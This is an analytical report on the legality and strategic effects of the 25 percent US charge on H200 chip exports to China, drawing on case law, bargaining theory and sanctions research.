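Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the president "adjust the imports" of a product if the Commerce Secretary finds, after an investigation, that those imports threaten national security. The Supreme Court accepts that this can include charging money, and upheld licence fees on imported oil in *Federal Energy Administration v. Algonquin* (1976). In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (February 2026), it held that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act did not authorise tariffs, and contrasted that law with Section 232, which does.

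It is harder to explain how this tariff addresses the threat that the Secretary found, which was American dependence on foreign chips. A chip that stops at a US laboratory on its way to China doesn't add to that dependence, because no American user relies on it. It is imported only because BIS requires the stop. The Congressional Research Service notes that a court might see the administration as "adjusting imports to impose tariffs", when the statute only allows it to impose tariffs to adjust imports. The timing also weakens the government's case, because Trump announced the 25 percent on 8 December 2025, two weeks before the Secretary delivered his report. Taken literally, the government's decisions in a single week of January 2026 treated these imports as a threat to national security and also required exporters to make them.

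The proclamation's explanation is that the threat comes from imports of AI chips that do not help build up the American technology supply chain, which includes chips in transit to China. The Secretary had also recommended the tariff as part of the first phase of a larger plan, with broader duties to follow once trade negotiations ended. A manufacturer could avoid the charge by making its chips in the United States, but that incentive is weak, since hardly anyone would build a factory to avoid the duty on two ageing products. Still, courts have traditionally given presidents some latitude under Section 232, and a judge who does so need only find the explanation arguable. *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), which ended judicial deference to agencies' readings of unclear statutes, may have narrowed that latitude.

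If Section 232 does not cover the tariff, the tariff may be unconstitutional. Dong points out that only Congress can levy taxes, so a charge that raises revenue without a statute authorizing it is unconstitutional whatever the administration calls it.

### Is it a tax on exports?

The Constitution's Export Clause forbids any "Tax or Duty" on "Articles exported from any State". Congress could remove the other two objections to the tariff by amending ECRA or Section 232, but it cannot authorise a tax on exports. According to Cleary Trade Watch's *Supreme Court Strikes Down IEEPA Tariffs* (2026), the Supreme Court relied on the clause in *Learning Resources*, reasoning that the emergency-powers statute would be partly unconstitutional if its power to regulate exports included a power to tax them.

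The Export Clause protects the process of exporting as well as the goods. In *Thames & Mersey Marine Insurance v. United States* (1915), the Court struck down a stamp tax on insurance policies for export voyages because insuring the cargo was an integral part of exporting it. The Court reaffirmed that ruling in *United States v. IBM* (1996), which concerned a tax on premiums paid to foreign insurers. Although the tax was not aimed at exports, the Court barred it where the insurance covered goods on their way abroad. Exporters must still pay general taxes, such as a tax on their net income, but the government may not tax goods in the course of exportation or because somebody intends to export them.

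The H200 tariff is vulnerable on both counts. The government can reply that customs collects the money on entry, and that importers have always paid duty on some goods they later re-exported. Drawback, the refund of duty on re-exported goods, is granted by Congress rather than required by the Constitution. This reply would probably be enough for an ordinary tariff, but the H200 exemptions cover nearly every chip that stays in the country, so the tariff falls almost entirely on re-exports. Dong writes that the revenue-sharing conditions in general "may" breach the Export Clause, but concludes that the H200 charge does breach it. The Export Clause objection looks the hardest of the three for the government to answer.

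Routing the chips through the United States weakens the government's position. Some cases suggest that the Export Clause covers only goods shipped from American soil, so a charge on H20s sent directly from Taiwan might have been lawful. But H200s are shipped from the United States, because BIS required them to pass through it.

A charge can be lawful under the Export Clause if it is a user fee, meaning payment for a government service. In *United States v. United States Shoe* (1998), the Supreme Court rejected that defence for a harbour tax set at a percentage of the cargo's value, because that value is a poor guide to how much the cargo's owner uses the port. In *Trafigura Trading v. United States* (2022), a federal appeals court struck down a charge on exported crude oil after considering whether the charge depended on the quantity or value of the exports, and how closely it was connected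 to the services the government provided.

The 25 percent looks too large to be a user fee, although Huang called it a fee for inspecting the chips. BIS approved 75,000 Nvidia chips for Tencent, and at $27,000 each the tariff on them would come to $506 million. The government would be charging that amount for testing done by an independent laboratory. Huang's description would also create a difficulty under ECRA, because a fee for inspecting goods before licensing them is close to what the Act forbids. As of March 2026, the administration did not appear to have argued that the charge was a user fee, according to the Congressional Research Service.

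### Who could sue?

A plaintiff in a federal court needs standing, which means an actual or imminent injury that the defendant caused and that a ruling would remedy. Companies that pay the tariff clearly have standing, but they have a strong reason not to sue, because BIS could stop granting the licences if a court took away the revenue.

At the assumed price of $27,000, Nvidia keeps $20,250 a chip if it pays the duty and does not sue. If it sues and wins, it keeps the full price, but only if the licences survive. A victory is therefore worth having only if the chance that they survive, *p*, is above 75 percent (*p* × 27,000 > 20,250). Counting the cost of making the chips would lower that threshold somewhat, but Nvidia's need for BIS's goodwill for its sales to the Gulf and elsewhere would raise it.

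This calculation changed in November 2026, when Nvidia stopped selling H200s to China. A company with no current sales to protect has less to lose by asking for its money back, and other importers have shown that such claims can succeed. By May 2026 the government was refunding the emergency-powers tariffs on a mass scale, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *Section 122 Global Tariffs Invalidated by the Court of International Trade* (2026). Waiting for another company to sue is riskier, because a ruling may help only the companies that brought the case. When the trade court struck down a separate 10 percent global tariff in May 2026, it gave relief only to the importers that had sued, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *Trade Court Limits Scope of Section 122 Tariff Relief* (2026).

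Dong proposes many other plaintiffs. If H200s reach China, rival chip sellers there face more competition, and so do American AI developers and the cloud companies that rent computing power to Chinese customers. American buyers may wait longer for chips or pay more. But these injuries come from the licences, so the plaintiffs would have to show that the government would stop licensing if it could not charge. Trump's remarks support that view, but BIS's licensing rule doesn't mention the 25 percent. Imminent harm is also harder to prove now than when Dong wrote in January, because Beijing has kept most of the chips out and Nvidia has stopped selling them.

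American states could have a clearer claim to standing, because the payment itself reduces their tax revenue. California taxes a share of a company's net income equal to the share of its sales made in the state. If Nvidia absorbed $600 million in tariffs and made a tenth of its sales in California, the state's 8.84 percent corporate tax would raise about $5.3 million less. That is a trivial amount for California, but the Supreme Court has accepted the loss of specific tax revenue as grounds for standing.

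The closest thing to a test so far is a Delaware case in which two Nvidia shareholders sued the company in state court in January 2026, claiming that ECRA forbids the government from requiring payment in connection with an export licence. They asked for access to company records, which might help them in a later claim against the directors but would not stop customs from collecting the tariff. No suit against the tariff itself, or ruling on it, had come to light by early December 2026. The senior Democrats on the two congressional tax committees have opened an investigation into the administration's dealings with Nvidia (Law360, *Top Dems Launch Probe Into Trump Admin's Nvidia Dealings*). They may find more evidence of the tariff's purpose, but they can't void it.

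### A licence that depends on nobody suing

A successful lawsuit against the tariff could disrupt a Chinese company's plans for a data centre built around H200s. The tariff and the licensing rule are separate instruments, so a ruling against the tariff would not by itself restore the presumption of denial. BIS might keep granting licences without the money, or it might stop, leaving the buyer with a partly equipped data centre. Opponents can't rely on the courts to stop the sales either, because a successful suit might remove the tariff while the exports continue.

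Legal risk is probably much smaller than political risk. BIS can change its review policy without public comment, and Beijing's import restrictions held up most of the approved chips. There is no sign that any buyer has cut an order for fear of an American lawsuit. Still, a ruling in the government's favour would give buyers some assurance that the arrangement could outlast the people who negotiated it. For now, the arrangement depends on exporters' reluctance to challenge officials who can refuse their next licence. Critics who want the 25 percent to be a firm condition of sale have little reason for confidence, since the 15 percent was also a condition and Nvidia did not pay it.

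## How can an exception weaken a control?

A licence to sell H200s to Tencent does not change the rules on Blackwell chips or on shipments through Malaysia. It could weaken those rules only by changing what people expect the US government to do next. Economists and political scientists have studied this kind of effect since the 1950s, mostly in work on wages, wars, inflation and crime. Their results apply to chips with some adjustment.

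### The advantage of being unable to give way

A negotiator can gain by giving up the freedom to compromise. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) illustrated this with a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At $17,000 he would gain $3,000 on the house but lose $5,000 on the bet, so he would rather walk away. A seller who knows this has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale. Schelling pointed out that the seller can undo this commitment by paying the third party to cancel the bet.

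Schelling applied the same reasoning to governments. If the executive branch is free to make the best deal it can, its partners may expect it to concede rather than let the talks fail. If a statute limits what it can offer, and Congress will not meet in time to change the statute, its position is firm. US chip controls are closer to the first case, since a foreign government or an exporter that wants BIS to change its review policy only has to persuade the executive branch.

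An exception can also damage a negotiator's reputation. A negotiator in many similar talks can plausibly refuse a concession by saying that everyone else would demand it too. The United States is in this position because it negotiates with China, the Gulf states and its allies over the same chips. But these parallel talks also make a public concession more damaging. According to Schelling, it can expose the earlier commitment as a sham and make the other side doubt the next one. A negotiator who has to concede therefore needs an excuse, preferably a new interpretation of the old commitment that the opponent finds convincing.

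BIS justified the exception by saying that controls should evolve with technology, but the 25 percent share makes that justification harder to believe. Schelling thought that commitments hold better when they rest on a principle than on a number, because one number is much like another. Huang and Trump had already discussed shares of 50 and 15 percent.

Schelling also warned against negotiating separate subjects together. If negotiators may discuss only tariffs on cheese and cars, the other side cannot win concessions by making threats about a third product. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked H20 licences to Chinese magnets, he gave Beijing a reason to think that it could obtain chips by restricting magnets.

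### Why officials make exceptions anyway

Officials may know all this and still grant the licence. Kydland and Prescott (1977) explained why in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, using the example of a flood plain. The government would prefer that nobody build there, and announces that it will not pay for dams. People build anyway because they expect the government to protect the houses once they exist. The government then builds the dams, because by that stage they are the best choice available. Although its goals have not changed, the result is worse than if a law had prohibited the houses.

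Suppose, for illustration, that matching chip controls by allies are worth $5 billion to the United States, and that a chip sale to China would bring $3 billion in revenue and other benefits but do $2 billion of harm to security. Once the allies have decided whether to match the controls, an official who judges the sale on its merits will approve it because it brings a net gain of $1 billion. But if the allies foresee the approval and decline to match the controls, the United States ends up with $1 billion instead of the $5 billion it could have had.

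The general point takes two lines of calculus. Let *x* be what an audience does today, π the policy that officials will choose tomorrow, and *S* the overall result for the country. An official choosing tomorrow, when *x* is already settled, picks the policy at which

∂*S*/∂π = 0.

Someone writing a rule today would also count the effect of the expected policy on the audience, and would pick the policy at which

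∂*S*/∂π + (∂*S*/∂*x*)(∂*x*/∂π) = 0.

This is Kydland and Prescott's condition when the audience makes only one decision. The second term is the value of credibility. The sceptic who thinks that only delivered chips matter in effect assumes this term is close to zero, because allies, smugglers and Chinese planners would do the same things whatever they expected of Washington. In that case, nothing is lost by judging each licence on its merits.

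Kydland and Prescott consider rules that specify in advance how policy will respond to changing conditions, so a rule in this sense can be flexible. One rule might permanently ban exports of chips above a TPP of 4,800, while another might allow exports of any chip two generations behind the best one on sale. The second would permit a growing range of exports without breaking a promise. But it requires officials to anticipate what will matter, and a chip two generations old might still be dangerous in large numbers.

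### What people learn from an exception

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways a government can show that it is serious. Leaders sink costs when they do something expensive upfront, such as mobilising troops. They tie their hands when they act so that backing down later would hurt them, usually because voters would punish them. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either signal, so an observer who sees one can trust it.

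Nvidia's charge on the H20 looks like a sunk cost, but the government gave way within four months. One explanation is that officials did not bear the cost themselves. Another is that Fearon's result, which rules out bluffing, is too simple. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, points out that mobilising troops both costs money and improves the chance of winning a war, and finds that bluffing is then possible. Chip controls may also combine an immediate cost with an effect on later incentives. They reduce sales at once, and as Chinese customers rewrite their software for Huawei's chips, Washington has fewer sales to win back by relenting.

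How much an exception damages a reputation depends on how surprising it would have been from a firm government. Suppose, again for illustration, that an ally sees a 70 percent chance that Washington is firm, meaning that it relaxes controls only for security reasons, and a 30 percent chance that it will trade them away. The ally thinks that a firm government would have had a 20 percent chance of making this particular exception, and a trading government an 80 percent chance. After the exception, the probability that Washington is firm is

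(0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.37.

Now suppose that Washington had published the conditions for an exception two years earlier and the buyer had met them. A firm government would then have been quite likely to grant the exception, say with a probability of 70 percent. By the same calculation, the ally would be 67 percent confident that Washington is firm, almost as confident as it was at the start.

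A stable, published exception need not weaken a control's credibility much, even if it lets through as many chips as an unpredictable one. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes something of this kind, a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. Countries outside the agreement could gain access to advanced chips if others could verify their assurances. China would then have a known route to looser restrictions, at least on paper.

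*Sovereign by necessity* (2026) describes a control on AI models instead of chips. A US government letter required a licence before any foreign person, anywhere, could receive Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. A second letter, on 26 June, let certain trusted partners and Anthropic's own foreign employees receive the more specialised model without a licence. International access to the more widely used model resumed on 1 July with tighter safeguards. A foreign customer would have struggled to predict any of these steps, though there may have been good security reasons for each.

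### Allies: will Washington undercut us?

An ally matches an American control if *r* × *B* > *K*. Here *r* is the chance that the United States holds firm, *B* is the benefit to the ally of a control that works, and *K* is the cost, mainly lost sales. *B* is multiplied by *r* because an ally that keeps its firms out of China gains little security if American firms then sell there.

In an illustrative case, an ally's benefit from joining is $6 billion and its cost is $3 billion. With *r* at 0.7, the expected benefit is $4.2 billion, so the ally joins. If an unexpected exception lowers *r* to 0.37, the expected benefit falls to about $2.2 billion and the ally stays out. If the exception follows published conditions and *r* falls only to 0.67, the expected benefit is about $4 billion and the ally still joins.

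An exception can also make joining cheaper for an ally. If allied firms may sell the same class of product as American ones, *K* falls. *B* probably falls too, because more computing power reaches China, so the net effect depends on how profitable and how dangerous the permitted products are. An ally has most reason to resent an exception that only American companies can use.

Powerful countries have sometimes dealt with this problem by limiting themselves. *Comment on Putting Economics Back into Geoeconomics* (2026) argues that the multilateral institutions the United States built after the Second World War worked partly as commitment devices. A chip rule that Washington could change only after consulting its partners would raise *r* in the same way, but it would also give those partners a say over American exports.

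### China: buy or build?

The target country builds its own chips if (1 − *q*) × *L* > *C*, where *q* is the chance that foreign supply stays open, *L* is the loss from being cut off without a substitute, and *C* is the cost of building one. Suppose, for illustration, that *L* is $100 billion and *C* is $40 billion. If China is sure of a ban, *q* is zero and the expected loss is the full $100 billion, so it builds. If it thinks there is an 80 percent chance that supply will stay open, the expected loss is $20 billion, so it doesn't. The break-even value of *q* is 0.6.

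A dependable exception could slow Chinese chipmaking, which complicates the complaint that exceptions weaken controls. A credible ban gives China the strongest reason to build its own chips. Sastry and colleagues warned in 2024 that denying compute would encourage a separate supply chain and so make later chip controls less effective. Ansari cites a game-theoretic model with a similar result, in which very strict controls speed up the rival's innovation and very lax ones let circumvention continue.

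An undependable exception probably would not persuade China to stop building its own chip industry. If *q* rises only to 0.3, the expected loss is still $70 billion, well above the $40 billion cost of building. China would keep building and buy American chips in the meantime, so Washington would have loosened its control without making China more dependent. An offer that might have worked in 2022 could also fail later simply because China has already spent more. Once it has spent $30 billion of the $40 billion, it needs only $10 billion more to finish, and it will stop only if *q* is above 0.9.

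*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models the same choice. A dominant country can threaten to withhold something that others need, and can demand money, trade restrictions or political concessions for continued access. Other countries anticipate this and subsidise domestic alternatives. In the simplest version of the model, which concerns financial services, every other country cuts itself off completely, and all end up worse off than they would be without coercion. The dominant country does better by committing in advance to limit its demands, because others are then willing to depend on it.

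In the model, the dominant country's demands drive other countries away even if it never cuts anyone off. A 25 percent charge is such a demand, at least if Nvidia passes it on, and a Chinese buyer who expects it to rise to 35 percent next year has a reason to support Huawei today. Clayton and colleagues also find that controlling 85 percent of an input gives a country much less power than controlling 95 percent, since the extra 10 percent available elsewhere may be enough for a medium-sized economy to hold out. China's economy is far larger than that, but the logic suggests that Beijing would want some domestic production even if it expected to import most of its chips.

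### Exporters: comply or lobby?

An exporter will spend up to *Δa* × *V* on lobbying, where *Δa* is how much the lobbying raises the probability of approval and *V* is the profit at stake. Suppose, for illustration, that Nvidia would win the whole Chinese market, which Huang valued at $100 billion a year, that half of this revenue would be profit before the 25 percent charge, and that Nvidia would pay the charge itself. *V* would then be $25 billion a year.

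When nobody expects a ban to change, lobbying might raise the chance of approval by a tenth of a percentage point, which is worth $25 million. If the company has just seen the president overturn such a ban, it might reasonably expect lobbying to raise the chance by five percentage points, which is worth $1.25 billion. The company could sensibly spend up to these amounts, though it could get a meeting for less. The difference between them shows why one exception encourages requests for another. Huang told Congress under oath that selling Blackwell chips to China would be good for America, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026).

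If BIS instead publishes its conditions, approves every application that meets them and refuses the rest, an exporter can hardly improve its chances through persuasion and does better to spend its money on meeting the conditions. The January 2026 rule sets many conditions but lets BIS refuse applicants who meet them, so exporters have reason to spend money on both compliance and persuasion.

### Smugglers: is the risk worth it?

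The economist Gary Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, treated breaking the law as an ordinary choice under uncertainty. An offender who earns *Y* and faces a penalty *F* with probability *p* has an expected utility of

*pU*(*Y* − *F*) + (1 − *p*)*U*(*Y*),

and commits the offence if this exceeds what he could get from doing something else. For a person who neither likes nor dislikes risk, the rule becomes simple. A smuggler ships if *G* > *p* × *F*, where *G* is the gain over what he could earn legally.

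A dealer might stand to make an extra $2 million on a shipment of servers, and to lose the equivalent of $15 million in fines, seized goods and prison time if caught (the figures are again illustrative). If he puts the chance of punishment at 20 percent, the expected penalty is $3 million and he stays out. If he then concludes from the H200 licences that prosecutors will care less about chips bound for China, and lowers his estimate to 10 percent, the expected penalty drops to $1.5 million and he ships, even though the statutory penalty has not changed.

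A legal channel also affects the dealer's extra gain from smuggling, the left-hand side of the rule. Becker noted that better earnings from lawful work reduce offences, and licensed sales could both provide such work and lower the price of smuggled goods. If the dealer's extra gain falls from $2 million to $1 million, he stays out even at a 10 percent chance of punishment. Which effect is larger is an empirical question. But the price falls only once licensed chips arrive in China, whereas the dealer can revise his estimate of the risk as soon as he reads the news. Most of the approved H200s are still outside the mainland, so the exception may have encouraged smugglers without yet doing much to undercut them.

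The benefit is also limited to buyers who can get a licence and to products that are close substitutes for the licensed one. A military laboratory that BIS would refuse still has to pay a smuggler, and so does a company that wants Blackwells and would not settle for H200s.

Higher penalties might not restore a control that an exception has weakened. Becker reported a common view among people with judicial experience that offenders respond more to the likelihood of punishment than to its severity. He showed that theory predicts this for people who enjoy risk, whereas severity matters more to people who dislike it. An established server distributor with a business to lose is probably risk-averse, while a shell company set up last month may be risk-seeking.

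### What difference does the fee make?

The government could have licensed the H200 without taking a share of the sales. Because it takes one, it gives up more money if it refuses a licence. Suppose 100,000 H200s sell at the assumed price of $27,000, for a total of $2.7 billion, and half of that is again profit before the charge. Without the 25 percent charge, the federal government would collect about $280 million in corporate income tax at the 21 percent rate. With it, the government collects $675 million at customs and about $140 million in tax on the smaller profit, or about $815 million in total, nearly three times as much.

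Revenue sharing gives the government an incentive to approve licences, but a weaker one than it may sound. The federal government takes in more than $5 trillion a year, and the BIS official who reviews an application gets none of the money. The incentive matters more for a president who wants a visible return from a deal, and it would grow if the government owned part of Nvidia. Cameron reports that Trump has said he considered having the government take an equity stake. The government would then profit from Nvidia's sales everywhere, including those that BIS is supposed to consider refusing.

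The fee also affects what others can infer. If a government acting rationally grants a licence, it must think that the harm *H* is smaller than the payment *T* plus any other gains *W*, such as trade concessions or Chinese dependence on American technology:

*H* < *T* + *W*.

If Washington grants the licence for free, it must think that the harm (*H*) is smaller than the other gains (*W*). A free licence is therefore more reassuring about the chip than a paid one. If the money tipped the balance, the harm must have been greater than all the other gains, with $6,750 a chip making up the difference. If the sale would have gone ahead anyway, observers can learn nothing about the harm from the fee, only that Washington saw a chance to collect money. Officials have given too many reasons for the sales for outsiders to know which explanation is right.

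Defenders can reply that every licence weighs risk against economic benefit, with or without a payment, and that the 25 percent only makes this trade-off visible. A government that permits machine tool exports also accepts some risk in return for jobs and profits. Becker answered a similar objection, that fines let people buy the right to offend, by arguing that any punishment is a price and that six months in jail is a price measured in time.

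A price can also ration sales. A Chinese company that values an H200 at $30,000 would buy one at $27,000 but not at $33,750, the price if Nvidia passed on the whole charge. Becker's analysis indicates how large the charge should be. If catching offenders costs nothing, the best fine equals the harm done by one more offence, and people then offend only when they gain more than others lose.

The actual fee fits that formula poorly. It is the same percentage for the car maker BYD as for Tencent, although they would use the chips differently, and it does not increase with the number of chips already in China. If Nvidia absorbs the fee, the buyer's price does not change, so the fee does not ration chips among Chinese buyers. If Nvidia passes it on, the chips go to the buyers willing to pay the most, who could well be the most capable AI laboratories or a military contractor. Rationing by price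 works well when all buyers are about equally harmful, but export licensing exists because some buyers are more harmful than others.

The fee also changes the exporter's incentive to lobby. On the assumptions used above, it halves Nvidia's annual profit from the Chinese market from $50 billion to $25 billion, so the company has less reason to lobby for access. But each percentage point off the fee would then be worth $1 billion a year, which gives the company a reason to lobby for a lower fee.

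### What each audience should do if the argument is right

The decision rules lead to different behaviour depending on whether people see an exception as dependable.

| Audience | After an exception that looks unpredictable | After an exception that looks dependable |
|---|---|---|
| Allies | Delay new controls; ask for exceptions of their own | Match the remaining controls; use the same exception |
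| China | Buys what it can and keeps subsidising domestic chips; presses for the next model | Signs long supply contracts; spends less on substitutes |
| Exporters | Apply for products that are still off limits; put more into lobbying | Apply mainly for eligible products; put more into compliance |
| Smugglers | Ship more of the chips that no exception covers | Ship fewer of the licensed chips and close substitutes |

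Changes caused by expectations should begin when the government announces an exception, while changes caused by the chips themselves should begin only after the chips are delivered.

Some obvious indicators are ambiguous. China could keep investing in chipmaking because Beijing finds a ban credible or because it distrusts an exception, so the amount of American hardware that Chinese firms try to buy at the same time is more informative. Black-market prices can mislead too. The premium on smuggled chips should fall if legal supply undercuts smugglers, but also if smugglers become less afraid of getting caught and more of them enter the trade. The number of smuggled chips would fall in the first case and rise in the second.

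## What does research on sanctions find about reputation, exemptions and enforcement?

Too few chip exceptions have been granted to test statistically whether they damage credibility, so the nearest evidence comes from economic sanctions. Political scientists have compiled the outcomes of decades of sanctions that governments threatened, imposed, relaxed or failed to enforce. The main difference from chip controls is that most sanctions seek a concession from the target, such as the end of a weapons programme, whereas a chip control can deny China computing power even if Beijing concedes nothing.

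### Threats that work leave no sanction behind

*Success of economic sanctions threats* (Walentek, Broere and colleagues, 2021) uses a 1991 dispute between the United States and Israel to show how hard it is to tell why a threat worked. George H. W. Bush's administration wanted Israel to stop building settlements in the occupied territories because the construction endangered a peace conference in Madrid. When Prime Minister Yitzhak Shamir refused, the administration threatened to cancel a $10 billion loan for housing, and Israel eventually gave way. Several factors could explain the outcome, since Israel stood to lose a great deal of money, it knew its ally well enough to judge that the threat was serious, and Bush faced pressure at home not to back down.

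A data set of imposed sanctions would omit this success, because Israel conceded to the threat. Targets that expect a sanction to do serious damage have reason to concede early, so those that resist tend to be the ones that can withstand the damage or care most about the issue. Studies of imposed sanctions therefore cover mostly hard cases and overstate how often economic coercion fails.

This selection problem can even reverse a conclusion about credibility. Suppose a sender with a firm reputation threatens 100 targets. Sixty concede at once. The sender sanctions the other 40, and ten of those concede later. It succeeds 70 times, but only 25 percent of its imposed sanctions work. Now suppose its reputation suffers, and 30 of the 60 targets that would have conceded at once wait to see whether it acts. It sanctions 70 targets and 35 concede, including 25 of those that waited. The success rate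 of imposed sanctions doubles to 50 percent, although total successes fall to 65 and the sender imposes 30 more sanctions.

Researchers now reduce this bias with the Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions (TIES) data, which record threats as well as imposed sanctions, although private threats are harder to record. *Institutions and Severe Costs Predict Sanctions Success at All Stages* uses these data and finds that severe costs to the target and the involvement of international institutions predict success both when governments threaten sanctions and when they impose them.

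Chip controls have the same problem. A dealer who decides against smuggling leaves nothing for customs to seize, and an exporter that expects a refusal may never apply for a licence. Seizures alone therefore don't show how well the controls deter smuggling, and the refusal rate doesn't show how strict a licensing policy is.

### After Washington backs down

*Sending a Message* (Peterson 2013) is the study closest to the credibility argument. It examines whether targets' responses to US sanction threats from 1971 to 2000 depended on how Washington had treated other governments that resisted. Peterson found strong evidence that targets were less likely to give in when the United States had recently backed down from a threat, and somewhat weaker evidence that they were more likely to give in when it had recently imposed sanctions on a government that resisted.

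That supports the claim that a concession to one country affects how others behave. But presidents don't back down at random. A president preoccupied with a war or an election might drop a threat against one country and also look unlikely to carry out the next. The next target would then have good reason to resist even if it had never heard of the earlier retreat.

Selling an exemption also differs from making an empty threat. Peterson studied threats that Washington dropped when a target resisted. The H20 restriction was already in force when officials relaxed it, and they said they were getting magnets, and later money, in return. Dropping a threat for nothing encourages the next target to ignore threats, whereas trading a restriction away encourages it to make an offer. Both weaken a rule that was supposed to be fixed, but only dropping a threat suggests that the restriction will do the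 target no harm.

Other research gives more support to those who doubt that credibility matters. In *Coercion, Information, and the Success of Sanction Threats* (2013), Taehee Whang, Elena McLean and Douglas Kuberski compared two explanations of why threats work. Threats might succeed because they inform the target that the sender is determined, or because the target depends on its economic ties with the sender. Their statistical model allowed for each government anticipating the other's moves. They found no evidence for the information explanation and robust support for the dependence explanation. *Using the Carrot as the Stick* similarly reports that governments that receive more US aid give in to US threats more often.

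Earlier studies had measured dependence by total trade, which is a poor guide when a sanction covers one product or one bank. Walentek and colleagues instead used the TIES estimates of what each sanction would cost. Threats succeeded much more often when the expected cost was high. To measure uncertainty about the sender's resolve, they mapped the world's formal alliances as a network and assumed that governments close to each other in it can better judge each other's resolve. They also used the sender's level of democracy as a proxy for how much an empty threat would hurt its leaders at home. Close ties and a democratic sender made threats more effective relative to imposed sanctions.

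Belief may therefore have more effect on when a target concedes than on whether it does. The evidence is indirect, because allies also share more interests, and a target might concede early to protect the relationship.

The results from Peterson and from Whang and colleagues are compatible. A target that has followed Washington's record closely may learn little from a new threat because it has already judged how serious Washington is. But if dependence matters most, keeping Chinese companies reliant on American chips could preserve more leverage than always refusing to sell them.

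### Does a reputation carry over?

Peterson assumes that governments draw lessons from how Washington has treated others. Cold War strategists made the same assumption on a larger scale when they argued that a retreat in Asia would invite a challenge in Europe. Several political scientists then searched the historical record for leaders who had reasoned this way and found few.

Jonathan Mercer argued that when an adversary backs down, leaders attribute this to circumstances instead of weak character, so a reputation for irresolution never forms. Daryl Press studied European politics in the 1930s and Soviet-American relations during the Cold War. He found that Nazi leaders and American policy-makers looked at the balance of power and the stakes, and he found no evidence that they predicted their opponents' behaviour from earlier retreats. On this view, a Chinese planner trying to predict whether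 Washington will restrict a chip should study what the chip can do and what Beijing could offer, and ignore what happened to the H20.

Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo disagree. In *What American Credibility Myth?*, published in War on the Rocks, they point to research showing that governments that make concessions to separatist rebels face more challenges, and that countries that honour their alliances get better terms from new partners. They reply to Press that a record of backing down changes what others think a government cares about, and that by the time a crisis begins, advisers discuss "interests" without mentioning how they formed that view. For example, Argentina's junta invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982 partly because Britain had negotiated its way out of earlier colonial disputes, most recently over Rhodesia. A historian who read only the papers from after the invasion would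 find no direct sign that Britain's record had mattered.

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo tested whether countries that yield face more challenges, using 2,332 militarised disputes between 1816 and 2001. A country that had yielded without fighting in the previous year was more than twice as likely to face a new challenge as one that had not yielded in ten years, after adjusting for military power, distance, alliances and number of recent disputes. Without the adjustment for recent disputes, it was over two and a half times as likely, so part of that larger difference arose because some countries get into more disputes of every kind.

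Three further results suggest how far a reputation might spread from one chip decision. Leaving out challenges by the country that had won the concession reduced the increase in risk from over 100 percent to about 60 percent, so other countries learned from the concession too, but less. A country that had yielded over territory was more than 15 times as likely to face a new territorial challenge, whereas yielding over other matters had a much smaller effect that could not be distinguished from chance. A change of leader made no measurable difference. If the same holds for export controls, the H200 licences should affect expectations about Blackwell chips far more than expectations about Taiwan, and a change of president would not remove that effect.

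These are large relative effects on rare events. A country with a 2 percent chance of being challenged in a given year would have a little over a 4 percent chance after backing down. Countries that yield may also be weak in ways that the usual measures of power miss, and weakness itself attracts challenges. The researchers compared each pair of countries with its own history to remove lasting differences of this sort, but this cannot remove a weakness that develops just before a country yields.

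War on the Rocks' *Doubling Down on Reputation* (2016) counters that the record of American coercive threats does not fit a simple explanation based on reputation. It quotes the Russian foreign-policy editor Fyodor Lukyanov, who thought it "totally clear" that Barack Obama's decision not to bomb Syria in 2013 had nothing to do with Russia's invasion of Ukraine. One editor's opinion does not settle what Vladimir Putin believed, but the example is a warning against assuming that one event caused another because it came first, and chip policy now offers many chances to make that mistake.

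The statistical evidence that reputation matters seems stronger than the evidence against it, because the case studies cover situations where the effect would be hardest to see. The statistical evidence favours a modest version of the theory, in which people who see a concession learn most about closely related decisions.

### Enforcing a sanction against one's own firms

A government can also lose credibility by failing to punish violations, even if it announces no exceptions. In *When Are Sanctions Effective?* (2014), Navin Bapat and Bo Ram Kwon use a game-theoretic model to show that governments often have reasons not to enforce their own sanctions laws. Sanctions restrict companies in the country that imposes them, and those companies may lose market share if enforcement is strict.

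Suppose a target buys $10 billion of some product a year. If the sender's companies supply 90 percent of it, strict enforcement deprives the target of $9 billion in goods and the companies of $9 billion in sales. If they supply 10 percent, enforcement costs them only $1 billion, but it has little effect on the target. The sender therefore has the most leverage where enforcement costs its own companies the most, and the damage to them lasts longer if a foreign rival takes over their customers.

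Advanced chips are an extreme case because Nvidia, the most valuable US chip designer, had few serious competitors when the controls began. This gave Washington great leverage and Nvidia a strong reason to resist. Huawei has more to gain from the controls each year as its products improve, so commercial pressure may make enforcement harder to sustain even if the military case for it stays the same.

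Governments can enforce sanctions by punishing many small violations or a few large ones, and the United States has tried both. According to CNAS (2019), a Washington think tank, the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which administers US economic sanctions, took 153 enforcement actions against companies in 2003 and seven in 2018, while the average penalty rose from $22,858 to $8,231,676. Total penalties therefore rose from about $3.5 million to $57.6 million.

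In *Going Fishing versus Hunting Whales* (2020), Bryan Early and Keith Preble trace how OFAC came to concentrate on large sanctions violators under Obama. The emphasis of US sanctions policy had moved from Cuba to Iran during George W. Bush's presidency. This motivated new laws with heavier penalties, which made the new enforcement approach possible.

If the number of violations had stayed constant between those two years, a company's chance of a penalty would have fallen by 95 percent, but the expected cost of a violation would have risen more than sixteenfold. By Becker's simple rule for a risk-neutral offender, deterrence would have improved. Executives may respond even more strongly than this calculation implies, because people tend to overestimate the likelihood of events they can easily recall, such as a huge fine on a famous bank. Olson (2026) summarises a newer paper by Preble and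 Early, which finds that penalties on prominent firms deter more per enforcement action than penalties on many smaller violators.

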